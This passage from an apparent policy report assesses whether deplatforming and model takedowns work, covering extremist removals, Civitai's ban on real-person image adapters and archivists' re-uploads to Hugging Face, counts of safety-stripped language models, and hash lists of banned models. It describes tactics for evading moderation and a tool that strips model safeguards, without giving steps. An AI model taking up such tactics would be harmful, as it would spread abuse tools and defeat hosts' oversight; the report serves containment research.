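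After the move, daily posts on the Trump site grew by about 121 more each day than under the old trend, enough over 120 days to cancel the initial fall. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 explain the rise, and the extra growth disappeared when they left out the last month. They may well be right, but four months is too short to show that the community had shrunk for good. The number of people posting recovered only about a third of its loss, so a smaller group was writing much more per person.

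This could mean that the ban had energized people. To find out, the researchers looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites, and found 8,651 for the Trump forum and 286 for the other. These users had posted unusually often on Reddit, and after moving they typically posted less, by about 43% for the Trump forum and 31% for the other. The decline was steepest among those who had posted most, though some of that drop is expected because people selected for an exceptionally busy period tend to be less busy in the next one.

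Among matched users of the Trump forum, the share of posts that an automatic tool scored as toxic rose by about a third. The change in the incel community was not statistically significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted users only on the official successor sites, so they would have counted anyone who moved to Telegram or another part of Reddit as having left.

*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studies Gettr, a small social network popular with the American right. It compares Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with similar Gettr users who still had Twitter accounts. The banned users were more active on Gettr and more likely to stay, but the groups were otherwise alike. People who can use both sites apparently need the smaller one less. The study covers only verified users, who are more likely to be posting for an audience than reading other people's posts.

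Parler, a social network with few rules, is the clearest case of displacement. It had about 2.3 million daily users when Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, and it stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels of Americans who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company record their internet use. The researchers could therefore see what people read as well as what they posted, and could follow them to ten other fringe services, including Gab, Rumble and Telegram.

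Researchers compared people who had used Parler in December 2020 with similar people who had used other fringe sites but not Parler. They measured how each group's daily chance of visiting a site had changed, then subtracted the second group's change from the first's. By this measure, Parler users' chance of visiting Parler fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones, while their chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points. The researchers found no significant change for all the fringe sites taken together.

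The study included only 135 Parler users on computers and 209 on phones, so it could have missed a modest overall fall. It also covered six exceptional weeks in American politics. Still, it tracked where people went more broadly than the other studies did, and it found no net reduction. Research that counts posts on only one successor site will tend to make removals look more effective than they are.

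### Kiwi Farms, and an owner who kept a backup

In August and September 2022, a group of companies tried to push a whole forum, Kiwi Farms, off the internet. It was the largest and longest-running forum for organised harassment, and some of its targets had killed themselves. One target, a Canadian trans activist, started a campaign on Twitter. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that overload them, then stopped serving the forum, and several similar companies followed. Later, some of the large networks that carry long-distance internet traffic refused to carry the forum's. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracks these events using a complete copy of the forum's 10.1 million public posts, messages from its Telegram channels and estimates of its web traffic.

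When Cloudflare withdrew, activity fell by only about 20%, because the forum was still available at another address. Searches for it rose sevenfold as the publicity made people curious. The forum went offline for a week in September and again in October. Both times, its users moved to the Telegram channels and returned when the forum did. They did not shift significantly to its main rival. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and traffic were all at about half their earlier levels.

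Vu and colleagues report that about 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of core members. These percentages probably exaggerate the effect, because they seem to be shares of everyone who had posted since 2013, including people who had lost interest years before the campaign. The fall in daily activity is better evidence. The forum also attracted nearly 1,500 newcomers. For the first two weeks, newcomers' posts were more than twice as toxic as before, by an automatic measure.

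Kiwi Farms recovered because its owner had a copy of everything, whereas Reddit holds the posts when it closes a community. The owner could put the forum up again wherever a company would carry it, and eventually started a hosting company for the purpose. The Twitter campaign against the forum faded within weeks, and its founder had announced that the forum was dead and it was time for the next campaign. Vu and colleagues conclude that court orders against one service provider after another are unlikely to do much unless someone also stops the people who maintain the site.

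### How a removal can both work and fail

| Removal | Reach on the original site | Activity elsewhere | Intensity among those who moved | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS on Twitter, 2015 (Berger and Perez) | Network stopped growing; repeatedly suspended users lost many followers | Telegram, mainly as a backup | Not measured | Through four months of data |
| Jihadists on Telegram, 2019 (CREST) | Large fall in posts | Several smaller apps; audience unknown | Not measured elsewhere; new Telegram channels posted very fast | No recovery by the time of writing |
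| Hate organisations on Facebook (Thomas and Wahedi) | Audience saw about 10% less hateful content | Not measured | Not measured; closest followers who stayed were worse at first | Backlash reversed within two months |
| r/The_Donald (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Reddit stopped most users posting, then closed it | New site had 55% fewer posts and 65% fewer users | Toxic share of posts up by about a third | 120 days, with posts rising again near the end |
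| r/Incels (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Reddit closed it | New site had 73% fewer posts | No clear change in toxicity | 120 days |
| Parler (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues) | Almost none while offline | Rose enough to offset the loss | Not measured | Six weeks, until Parler returned |
| Twitter after 6 January (McCabe and colleagues; Buntain and Snegovaya) | Misinformation fell; the bans' share of the fall is uncertain | Not measured | Not measured; users still on Twitter polarised at first | Drift to the centre over the next year |
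| Kiwi Farms (Vu and colleagues) | Posts, users and traffic about halved | Telegram, until the forum returned | Newcomers to the forum more toxic for two weeks | Still about half at the end of 2022 |

People who say a removal worked and people who say it only displaced the problem are often counting different things. After r/The_Donald moved to a new site, far fewer people posted and fewer newcomers arrived, which supports the first view for someone interested in the general public. The second view is supported by the committed group on the new site, whose language had become more hostile. Both views are right because the people who moved were not a fair sample of the original members.

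If posts fall to 45% of their old number and the toxic share rises by a third, the number of toxic posts is 0.45 × 1.33, or about 60% of what it was. By that count, the ban did more good than harm. But this counts all toxic posts as equal. If the danger comes from a few people who plan violence, and they are among those who moved, we learn very little about it from a 40% fall in toxic posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether a smaller but more toxic community is a better result, since nobody has established how either size or toxicity relates to real-world harm. Vu and colleagues had the same difficulty with Kiwi Farms, as they had no data on offline harassment.

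Parler is the exception in the table because almost all of its activity seems to have moved elsewhere. Its users were already on the fringe, so probably few of them were the casual visitors who normally drop away after a ban. They could also switch easily to other services that offered much the same thing.

### What made the effects last

The removals with lasting effects targeted the people who ran the networks. Facebook removed all the known leaders of an organisation at once, so nobody was left to tell returning members where to meet. The 2019 operation on Telegram deleted the administrators' accounts. In both cases a fairly small number of removals did a lot of damage, as one would expect where a few people do most of the work. By contrast, the companies that acted against Kiwi Farms left its owner able to rebuild.

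Persistence seems to matter at least as much. The two Telegram operations had the same target and the same police agency behind them, but only one had lasting results, and after that one new channels survived for two weeks instead of ten months. Berger and Perez likewise found that the losses built up with repeated suspensions. The opposite happened with Kiwi Farms, whose owner persisted after the campaigners moved on.

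For suspensions to cut extremists' reach, the alternatives also have to be worse. Telegram was a poor replacement for Twitter for IS because the general public was not there, but Gab and Rumble were good replacements for Parler's users. This is a reason to act against several sites together, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest after their study of Parler. It is also a reason to act early, since a community that has had less time to grow and prepare has fewer people to take with it. The moderators of r/The_Donald built their new website months before Reddit shut them out, and used the old forum to advertise it.

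These conditions come from a handful of cases that differ in many respects, and they tend to occur together. A company determined enough to remove every leader at once is probably determined enough to keep removing them. No one has varied one condition while holding the rest constant, so we can't say which matters most.

### An audience or a single copy

Propagandists need strangers to come across their material and those who like it to return. That is why a suspension hurts even when the user has a new account within the hour. It is also why the IS supporter was so dismissive of Telegram, since a channel that only committed supporters can find is almost useless for recruitment.

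Someone who wants a harmful AI model needs no audience and only has to find and download one working copy. The "archive" that the IS supporter thought inferior to Twitter would suit them well, as would a Telegram channel that lasts 14 days. That is too short to build a readership but long enough to download a model. Even the 64.4 GB main file of FLUX.2-dev takes only about an hour and a half on a 100-megabit connection, and a typical adapter takes seconds.

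Suppose 10,000 people would download a model from a well-known site, and after its removal nine in ten don't look elsewhere. If the model makes fake nude pictures of classmates, 9,000 people who might have used it for that have not, which is a large gain even if the remaining 1,000 are the most prolific. If the model helps with building a weapon, the gain depends on stopping the one or two people who would really use it, and they are very probably among the 1,000. The suspension studies agree that the most committed people are the most likely to follow the material elsewhere. The evidence therefore supports the weakest aim of containment, reducing casual access, but gives little hope for the strongest, keeping the model from a determined actor.

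The aim of having fewer copies lies in between, and here Kiwi Farms is a better guide than Twitter. Like the forum's backup, a model can be put up again by anyone who has the complete file, and it will work exactly as well on the new site. An IS supporter who returned to Twitter, by contrast, had to win back followers one at a time.

The analogy is closer for the people who make and distribute the models. Many of them want an audience, whether for money, reputation, or requests and feedback from users. Someone who publishes a new variant every week depends on people knowing where to look, much as an IS propagandist did, and repeated suspensions could shrink that following in the same way. That might reduce how many new variants get made and how quickly word of them spreads.

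## What happened when hosting sites removed harmful models?

The suspension studies suggest that removing a model should deter casual users but do little to stop someone who needs only one copy. Hosting sites have removed enough models to check this. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from 4chan's notoriously racist politics board. People who already had the file kept sharing it elsewhere. In August 2024 Runway withdrew the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had published on Hugging Face. Other users put copies back on the site, and a few months later Hawkins and colleagues found that the model was getting more than 3 million downloads a month there.

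Some early decisions were also inconsistent. The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* that a Hugging Face co-founder had taken down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's voice. The co-founder cited rules against political use and impersonation, but similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

Two more recent cases each involve thousands of models: a ban on image adapters that imitate real people, and the spread of language models with their safeguards removed. Hosts have mostly left those language models up, but researchers have counted enough copies to work out what removing them would do.

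### Civitai bans models of real people

By the end of 2024, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, was the main public source of adapters that imitate real people. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 variants among the models there that makers had tagged "celebrity". These averaged about 430 downloads each. The hundred most popular, 0.3% of the variants, accounted for 1.4 million downloads, nearly a tenth of the total. The number of variants was growing quickly, with almost 2,400 added in December 2024 alone.

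These variants came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half the accounts had uploaded only one. Tips don't seem to have been much of a motive, since all the celebrity variants together had earned roughly $1,500 in Civitai's virtual currency. Reputation may have mattered more. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that Civitai ran a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. The paper's survey of the site identified 8,243 different people imitated by Civitai models.

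At this time, Civitai banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but allowed models that could make such pictures, as long as the sample images were decent. The site could not control how people used a model after downloading it.

Card payment processors then pressured Civitai. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped people from earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. In May it banned models of real people, a decision it attributed partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the makers of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time. Two months later a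 competitor, Tensor.Art, announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure. 404 Media wrote in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* that makers were running out of easy places to host their work.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. This figure is consistent with the earlier count. If makers had kept uploading at December's rate, they would have added 12,000 variants by the end of May, for a total of about 46,000, not including models without the celebrity tag.

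### The archivists

Civitai announced the ban before it deleted anything, and gave uploaders "a short period of time" before removal. Other users had already begun to organise on Discord, a chat service, earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that more changes were coming. By July their channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face. Somebody had written software that transferred models from one site to the other in batches.

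The archivists gave the models neutral names on Hugging Face, such as "Test model", so that nobody searching for an actress's name would find them. They built a separate website as an index. A visitor could enter a model's name, its old Civitai address or its SHA-256 hash, and get a page with sample pictures and links to the copies.

For *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, 404 Media found the copies by entering Wagner and Cetinic's data into this index. Using a spreadsheet of the deleted models' names, old addresses and hashes, the journalist found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had found almost 200 deepfake variants there the previous December. Their count left out rarely downloaded models and covered only two model families, so the true increase was probably smaller than the 25-fold rise these counts suggest, but it was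 clearly large.

About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one site within two months. This is the minimum number that moved elsewhere, because the archivists were still uploading, the journalist could find only copies that the index listed, and nobody knows how many more people kept on their own computers or shared privately. A tenth of the models could also account for much more than a tenth of the use. Downloads were so concentrated on popular models that archivists who saved those first would have preserved most of what people wanted. The copies have no public download figures that would show whether they did.

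The ban also could not affect copies people had already downloaded, as Wagner and Cetinic point out in an updated version of their paper. Variants averaged 430 downloads each, so a few hundred people might have had a given model before Civitai deleted it.

### Would a shared list have caught the copies?

A list of cryptographic hashes shared by Civitai and Hugging Face would have caught every copy on Hugging Face if the copies were byte-identical to the Civitai originals. The evidence suggests that they were, but doesn't prove it. The index linked each original's hash to a copy, though an archivist could have made that link even if the copy had been altered. Still, the archivists had little reason to alter the files. They were moving the models in bulk to preserve them, and users could check an unaltered file's hash to confirm that it was the right one despite its meaningless name.

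Anyone with Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet could easily check this by comparing hashes, because Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file it stores. 404 Media does not report having done so.

Renaming a file doesn't change its hash. The neutral names and missing descriptions would have defeated a moderator who searched for celebrities, and they made it unlikely that an ordinary user would report the models, but they would have made no difference to an automatic check of the contents. Wagner and Cetinic's spreadsheet was already a hash list of the kind that the two companies could have shared. A journalist with no special access to either site used it to find thousands of banned models. (Civitai has an internal hash list of its own, but that cannot stop an upload to another company's site.)

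Such a list would have worked best at the start. Once uploads began to fail, the archivists could have altered the files slightly or gone to a different host. The extra effort for each model might have discouraged some volunteers, but hundreds of people had already organised themselves and written software for the job, and they would not all have given up.

Hugging Face would also have had to decide to remove these models. Its rules at the time prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. 404 Media found nothing in the rules that explicitly forbade a model of a real person, and noted that a few of the deleted models, such as two of Vladimir Putin, might be used for satire. Hawkins and colleagues read the rules more strictly, citing a clause against publishing content without the consent of the people represented. They conclude that every model of a real person they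 found on Hugging Face probably broke that clause. A match would therefore have shown that Civitai had banned the model, but Hugging Face would still have decided whether to remove it, much as GIFCT's members decide for themselves what to do about a listed video.

The archivists' index also shows a risk in hash lists, because the same hash that lets a host recognise a banned model lets an enthusiast look up where to get it. A host that published the hashes of everything it had banned would give archivists a list of what to save and a reliable way to label it. It would have been too late to keep the hashes of these 50,000 models secret, because Civitai used the hashes to identify the models on its site while they were still up. Secrecy might help more with models that a host bans soon after upload, before they have much of a following.

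### Partial removal on Hugging Face

More than a week after 404 Media's report, the models were still on Hugging Face. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a July 2025 investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, examined some of the worst. One model was explicitly for making sexual images of an actress and produced a teenage-looking likeness of her. It had been up for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban. Dozens of others had file names that made their purpose clear. A few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the material, and one mentioned its connection to the archive project in its profile.

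Transformer sent Hugging Face links to everything it had reviewed. The company removed some of the models and left others, including a video model of the same actress whose description referred to a film released when she was 15. It did not close the prolific uploaders' accounts, which still held many more models of the same kind. A spokesperson said the team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report what they found.

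Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reports that Hugging Face later changed its terms to limit the misuse of hosted models, after warnings in Australia about harm to young people there. But in June 2026, Transformer found one user with more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of people in and around American politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge, according to its second report, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Most of the accounts from its report the year before still existed, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content, including the model of the teenage-looking actress.

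Hugging Face removed models when journalists sent it a list of addresses, and it removed more over a year. It did much less about the people who uploaded them. The suspension studies suggest that lasting effects come from acting against the organisers. In this case, journalists had already identified the most active accounts, and the owner of at least one was open about their role.

Nobody outside Hugging Face knows how many harmful models and tools it has removed. Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company for this number in July 2026, in a letter that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. She was responding to research by the watchdog AI Forensics on Spaces, the pages where people can run a model in their browser without downloading it. AI Forensics found that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces would undress a clothed woman in a photograph on request.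 The watchdog also set up its own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use, to see what people would ask for. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and more than 80% of those were to undress or sexualise a person. That is nearly three in five of all requests, so there was clearly still demand more than a year after Civitai's ban. These tools work on a photograph of anyone without an adapter for that person, so a list of banned adapters would not affect them.

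### A year later

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) gives a wider view of where banned image models go. The researchers searched eight hosts for image models whose descriptions advertised a prohibited use, and had found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. They counted a use as prohibited if at least one of seven hosts' policies prohibits or restricts it, so models for making ordinary pornography and copyrighted cartoon characters account for most of the total. They counted different versions and copies on different sites separately, and about 41% of the entries were copies that one host had taken from another.

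One of the eight sites is an index set up to preserve access to models that Civitai and others had removed. It lists 8,318 of the models, and Wang and colleagues found that 997 of these, or 12%, were still available after Civitai had removed them. The 12% is a share of the index's listings, so it isn't comparable to 404 Media's finding that a tenth of deleted models were on Hugging Face. It also doesn't show what share of all removed models are still available, which would require a count of everything Civitai had removed, including models that nobody archived.

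The index mostly holds descriptions and links. Many of the files are on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 repositories (the pages where users store model files) belonging to 424 accounts. A third of these repositories held more than 100 files each. Judging by the file names, two apparently held the same 9,982 files, so someone had apparently copied an existing backup. Four in five repositories had no description or an empty one, and fewer than one in eight of those with harmful models carried Hugging Face's label for adult content.

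Judging by these numbers, Hugging Face could probably do a great deal by acting against a few hundred accounts. It would not need to know the files' purpose in advance, since the index links to them publicly. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share hashes of models that break their rules, track copies and tell one another when they remove something. They did not test how many of the 3,820 files would match the hashes of the originals.

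They also found that new entries peaked in April 2025, around the time of Civitai's earlier rule change. Most were on the index, and nearly four-fifths of those are dated 24 April, the day after Civitai announced the stricter rules. A bulk import by archivists seems the more likely explanation, because everything on the index is a copy from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues instead call it a migration, and suggest that the change may have influenced where developers put their models. But developers uploaded 451 of these models to Civitai in April and 446 in May, so the stricter rules had little immediate effect on the supply of models that broke them.

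The later ban on models of real people may have done more, at least to reduce open advertising. Wang and colleagues classed only 935 of the 23,947 models as imitating real people, far below the count of almost 35,000 from December 2024. But the two studies searched in different ways. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model with Civitai's celebrity tag. Wang and colleagues searched for a small set of words from the hosts' policies, so they would have missed many models whose pages gave only a person's name or no name.

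Civitai's ban probably achieved, in part, the weakest aim of containment, which is to reduce casual access. Before the ban, people could type a name into the largest site of its kind and see what was available. Afterwards, they had to know that an archive existed and how to use it. This was a modest obstacle, and Transformer remarked that the material was not difficult to find. Extra steps usually deter some people, but the ban did nothing to stop a determined person. Its effect on the number of copies is unclear, because it deleted 50,000 files from one site and prompted people to make thousands more elsewhere.

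### When copies outnumber originals

Most copying of safety-stripped language models happens before anyone takes them down. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for these models using 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It found 17,727 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and judged 12,360 of them relevant. These include 3,471 originals, in which someone had deliberately removed a model's safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies. The rest are merged models and training data.

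Most of the copies are quantised versions that people make for convenience. Each original has 2.4 such copies on average, but the number varies widely. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while the other originals averaged fewer than two. A commercial AI service had paid someone to make one model, which had 73 copies.

The people who remove safeguards and the people who repackage the results are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had made originals, of which 24% also repackaged models and three-fifths had published just one original. Repackaging is far more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts do it, but three of them produced 4,205 of the 8,164 copies (52%).

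These counts are rough. GPT-5 sorted the repositories in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not have people check a sample of its decisions. When Wang and colleagues checked GPT-5 on a similar task, sorting image models by harmful use, it was right 90% of the time. A similar error rate here would put more than a thousand of the 17,727 repositories in the wrong category. Other researchers also reached quite different totals. 10a Labs cites one study that examined 8,608 safety-stripped models and another that found 11,000.

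10a Labs counted repositories, but there are fewer distinct models than repositories because two accounts may have repackaged the same model in nearly the same way. One repository also often holds the same model at several levels of compression, and a hash list would need an entry for each.

Suppose Hugging Face wanted to remove these models. The originals and copies together come to 11,635 repositories, and it could start with either.

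| What Hugging Face deletes | Repositories deleted | Share of repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| Every original | 3,471 | 70% |
| The three largest repackagers' copies | 4,205 | 64% |
| Both | 7,676 | 34% |

Deleting the copies from three accounts would remove 36% of the repositories, while deleting every original would remove 30% and require action against more than a thousand accounts. 10a Labs therefore calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply, and argues that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce availability.

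That second conclusion goes too far. The copies are so unevenly spread that there may be many originals nobody has repackaged. Each of those would disappear from Hugging Face with one deletion, though few people would notice because they are probably the less popular models. People also use originals to make copies in other formats, and a compressed copy is a worse starting point because its lost precision can't be fully restored. To judge how much a removal would achieve, we would need to know how many models would have no copy left on the site, and the published totals don't include that number.

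### How quickly the copies would come back

Hosting sites that purge harmful models also have to keep up with new ones. In the 22 months to October 2025, people published about 89 safety-stripped originals a month. Then a free tool appeared that reduced the work to a single command. Previously, it had required some knowledge of how language models work internally. Over the next four and a half months, people published an average of about 338 originals a month. The number of accounts that had published at least one original rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

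The timing makes it very likely that the tool caused much of this increase. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. The tool probably didn't cause the whole increase, because if it accounted for about 55% of the later output, other methods still produced some 150 originals a month, well above the old average. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, since 10a Labs could not identify the exact method for 38% of all originals. The growth may also be somewhat exaggerated. 10a Labs dated each repository by its publication, so its counts for the early months omit any that were published in 2024 and deleted before the search.

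At 338 originals a month and about 2.4 copies of each, people would make roughly 800 new copies a month. If Hugging Face deleted the three accounts' 4,205 copies, new ones could replace them in a little over five months.

This estimate assumes that other accounts would take over the repackaging at the same pace. Many accounts could do it, and the work is easy to automate, but the largest of the three may be hard to replace. That account describes itself as a team, uses a partly automated process and takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. Its users would have to find someone else willing to do this for free. The estimate also covers only the number of copies, not which models are copied. Most of the new copies would be of new models, so people who want the latest ones would probably have plenty of copies to choose from again after five months. An older model would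 come back only if somebody still wanted it enough to repackage it, so someone looking for a particular one might not find it.

One of the three accounts has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, since 10a Labs collected its data. It is not publicly clear whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner left. At the rate above, others could upload that many copies in five or six weeks. 10a Labs writes that the account's models persist as copies elsewhere, which is plausible for popular ones, but it gives no count from after the disappearance. Repeating the search could show how many of the 936 models are now harder to get, and whether the two remaining accounts or new ones have replaced them. It would be the first direct measurement of what removing a major repackager does.

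The third account shows why a host might hesitate to close such accounts. It belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of which are among the safety-stripped copies that 10a Labs counted. Closing it would remove dozens of ordinary models for every safety-stripped one. Another of the larger repackagers is a community of about 4,000 people who convert models to run on Apple computers. For accounts like these, a list of particular files makes more sense than a suspension. The other two accounts in the top three are easier to judge. By 10a Labs' measure, around three-quarters or more of what they published was safety-stripped, and one chose models by looking for words that advertised the missing safeguards.

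The repackaged models would be harder for a shared list to cover than the Civitai copies. Archivists moved the image adapters to another site, probably without changing the files, so one hash per adapter might have been enough. Repackagers routinely change the file, even when they aren't trying to evade anything, so someone would have to keep finding and listing each copy separately, across hundreds of new repositories a month.

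Removing these models from Hugging Face would also leave open another route that many people now use to get them. 10a Labs identified 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use safety-stripped models, and judged a quarter of them to be openly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud or similar purposes. The instructions for 43% of the programs mention a separate service that downloads and runs a model with one command, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. New programs began to multiply in mid-2025, as that service matured and several months before the surge in new models. The programs' makers seem to care more about easy installation than about a wide choice of models, and one family of models, which the service offers by default, powers 30% of the programs.

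## Who already keeps lists of banned models, and what have they caught?

At least two hash lists of banned AI models already exist. Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, keeps one and gives companies access on request. Civitai keeps another for its own site. Both cover models that make child sexual abuse material, probably the kind that hosts can most easily agree to ban.

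### Thorn's list

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) divides image and video models that can produce child sexual abuse material into three groups: those that do so when explicitly asked, those that sometimes do so unasked, and those optimised for the purpose, for instance by training on abuse images. It recommends that hosts remove every model in the last group, and they can find known ones by matching cryptographic hashes. Models in the other two groups can return once they have safeguards.

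Thorn offers companies a list of hashes for this check. It warns that the list covers only some of the models that exist, and has not published the number. It is also unclear which kinds of models are on the list. The 2024 guidance describes a list drawn from all three groups, which could include general-purpose image generators. But Invoke, an image-generation company that used the list, described the models on it as verified to have been optimised for making abuse material. Thorn may have narrowed the list, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise. The difference matters because a company can reasonably block a purpose-built model outright, but might want to keep a general-purpose one and add safeguards.

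The guidance also called on the industry to build a shared list of purpose-built models. Hugging Face and Civitai helped write it, and GIFCT's Thorley was one of its reviewers.

### From a user's report to a daily rescan

*Safety by Design*, Thorn's progress report for April 2024 to April 2025, describes how Civitai's list works (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025). When a user reports a model, Civitai asks for evidence, including evidence that the model made the images in question. Once Civitai verifies the report, it removes the model and adds its hash to the list. The site then automatically blocks anyone who tries to upload the same file.

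Civitai also checks its whole collection against the list every day. Suppose three people upload the same adapter in March and a user reports one copy in June. Blocking new uploads would leave the other two copies on the site, but the next daily check should find them.

Civitai reported removing 258 models optimised for child sexual abuse material and blocking 380 attempts to upload one. (It also counted 282 models removed because they were capable of producing such material, 15 of which it put back with safeguards. The report does not explain how far the two counts overlap.)

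The 380 blocked uploads are the best evidence so far that exact matching can catch harmful models. But a few persistent users could account for most of the attempts. Nobody has counted the altered copies that got through, so the share of re-uploads that the list caught is unknown.

Civitai supplied these figures itself, and Thorn did not audit them. They also don't fit the earlier totals that Thorn (2025) published. In October 2024 Civitai reported more than 400 blocked uploads since it joined the scheme, but six months later the total was 380. A running total should not fall, so Civitai may have changed what it counted. Civitai also said in October that it was removing roughly five to ten models a month, which would make 60 at most since April, but its total was 183 in the January 2025 report and 258 in the next. Either removals sped up sharply or the count changed. The figures are best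 read as a rough estimate that Civitai found a few hundred such models, about as many as the IWF found on one dark-web forum.

Civitai also relies on users to find models for its list. They submitted 13,156 reports linking models to child sexual abuse or exploitation, nearly 50 for every model that Civitai removed as capable of producing abuse material, though many may have been mistaken or repeated. Civitai did not test new models for this capability before hosting them, so anyone could download a model until someone reported it. Civitai acknowledged that this might delay detection, but said that it lacked the hardware to test every model and expected to launch a trial system later in 2025.

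### Why did Invoke find nothing?

Invoke ran a paid image-generation service on its own servers and gave away an open-source version that people could run on their own computers. Users could add their own models to either. According to Portnoff and Simpson, both versions blocked models on Thorn's list. When Thorn added new hashes, Invoke rechecked the models that customers had already uploaded to the paid service.

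Invoke reported no blocked uploads and no removals. These figures cover only its paid service, because the company had no way to collect data from the open-source version.

Some of Invoke's customers clearly wanted abuse material. The paid service detected 3,302 prompts that broke its rules on child sexual exploitation, and Invoke reported all of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States. Yet none of these customers tried to upload a model that matched the list.

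The most likely explanation is that people with models built for abuse avoided Invoke's paid service because it monitored prompts and reported offenders to the authorities. They could run the models privately at home, perhaps with Invoke's own free software. If anything deterred them from using the paid service, it was probably mostly the monitoring and reporting. There is little reason to think that customers knew which models were on Thorn's list, or that a list existed.

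The list may also have been too small. If it held a tenth of the purpose-built models in circulation, most customers who uploaded one would have gone undetected. Some uploads may have been altered copies of listed models, which the list would miss because it relies on cryptographic hashes.

Invoke didn't publish how many models customers uploaded, which would help in interpreting the lack of matches. By a rule of thumb, finding no matches in 1,000 uploads is consistent with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000, while finding none in 100,000 would suggest that customers hardly ever uploaded listed models. Invoke could also have examined which models the customers behind the 3,302 prompts were using. A list of purpose-built models could not have caught them if they were using ordinary image generators. If they were using purpose-built models that didn't match, the list was incomplete or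 the files had changed.

Civitai was more likely to find matches because its list consisted of models that people had already shared there. There is no public sign that Civitai and Thorn exchange hashes, so a model that Civitai banned might have passed Invoke's check.

Invoke's *Hosted Service Discontinued* reports that the company's paid service closed in October 2025, when the founding team joined Adobe, so it will produce no more results. Adobe (2025) also announced the team's move. Volunteers now run the open-source project. Its licence lets anyone modify the software, so a determined user could remove the check.

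### Who else uses Thorn's list?

Invoke is the only company publicly known to have used Thorn's list of models. Eleven companies signed up to Thorn's principles, including Civitai, Google, Meta, OpenAI and GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Hugging Face helped write the guidance but did not sign up. Neither did Ollama, which makes a popular program for downloading and running language models. There is no public evidence that Hugging Face, GitHub or Ollama checks files against the list, though a company could do so without announcing it. The list would probably catch little on Ollama because Thorn's categories cover only image and video models.

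Thorn's *Safety by Design* (October 2025), a review of the scheme's first year, called hosting and search "untapped chokepoints" and noted that model hosts were not consistently assessing uploads. Thorn had by then moved to annual progress reports, but in August 2026 its progress-report page still listed nothing newer.

Thorn's hashes of abuse images are much more widely used. The *Annual transparency report 2025* from the Tech Coalition, an industry group working against child sexual exploitation, covers a survey of 57 member companies. Eighteen used Thorn's hash list and 22 used the IWF's. Many companies therefore already trust Thorn to tell them what to block, although most of them don't host AI models.

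A list of models would be easier to share than a list of videos in one respect, because any company can compute the same SHA-256 hash of a model. Companies use incompatible hashes for video, so the coalition and its partners have had to rehash more than 784,000 known abuse videos to let companies match them.

### Malware checks on Hugging Face

Hugging Face already checks its files for malware, which shows that a large host can screen uploads routinely. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the site scans every file whenever someone changes a repository. Since October 2025, the site has also displayed results from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs. VirusTotal (2025) says users can see these results before they download a file. VirusTotal indexes its reports by hash, so anyone can look up a known file without sending a copy. Checking a model against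 Thorn's list would work much the same way.

The number of models is no obstacle either. The security company Protect AI says in *4M Models Scanned* that it has scanned 4 million models on Hugging Face through a partnership that began in October 2024.

These checks wouldn't catch a model made for abuse. They scan model files for code that runs when someone opens the file, which an attacker can use to take over the computer or steal passwords. An adapter for making abuse images need not contain any such code.

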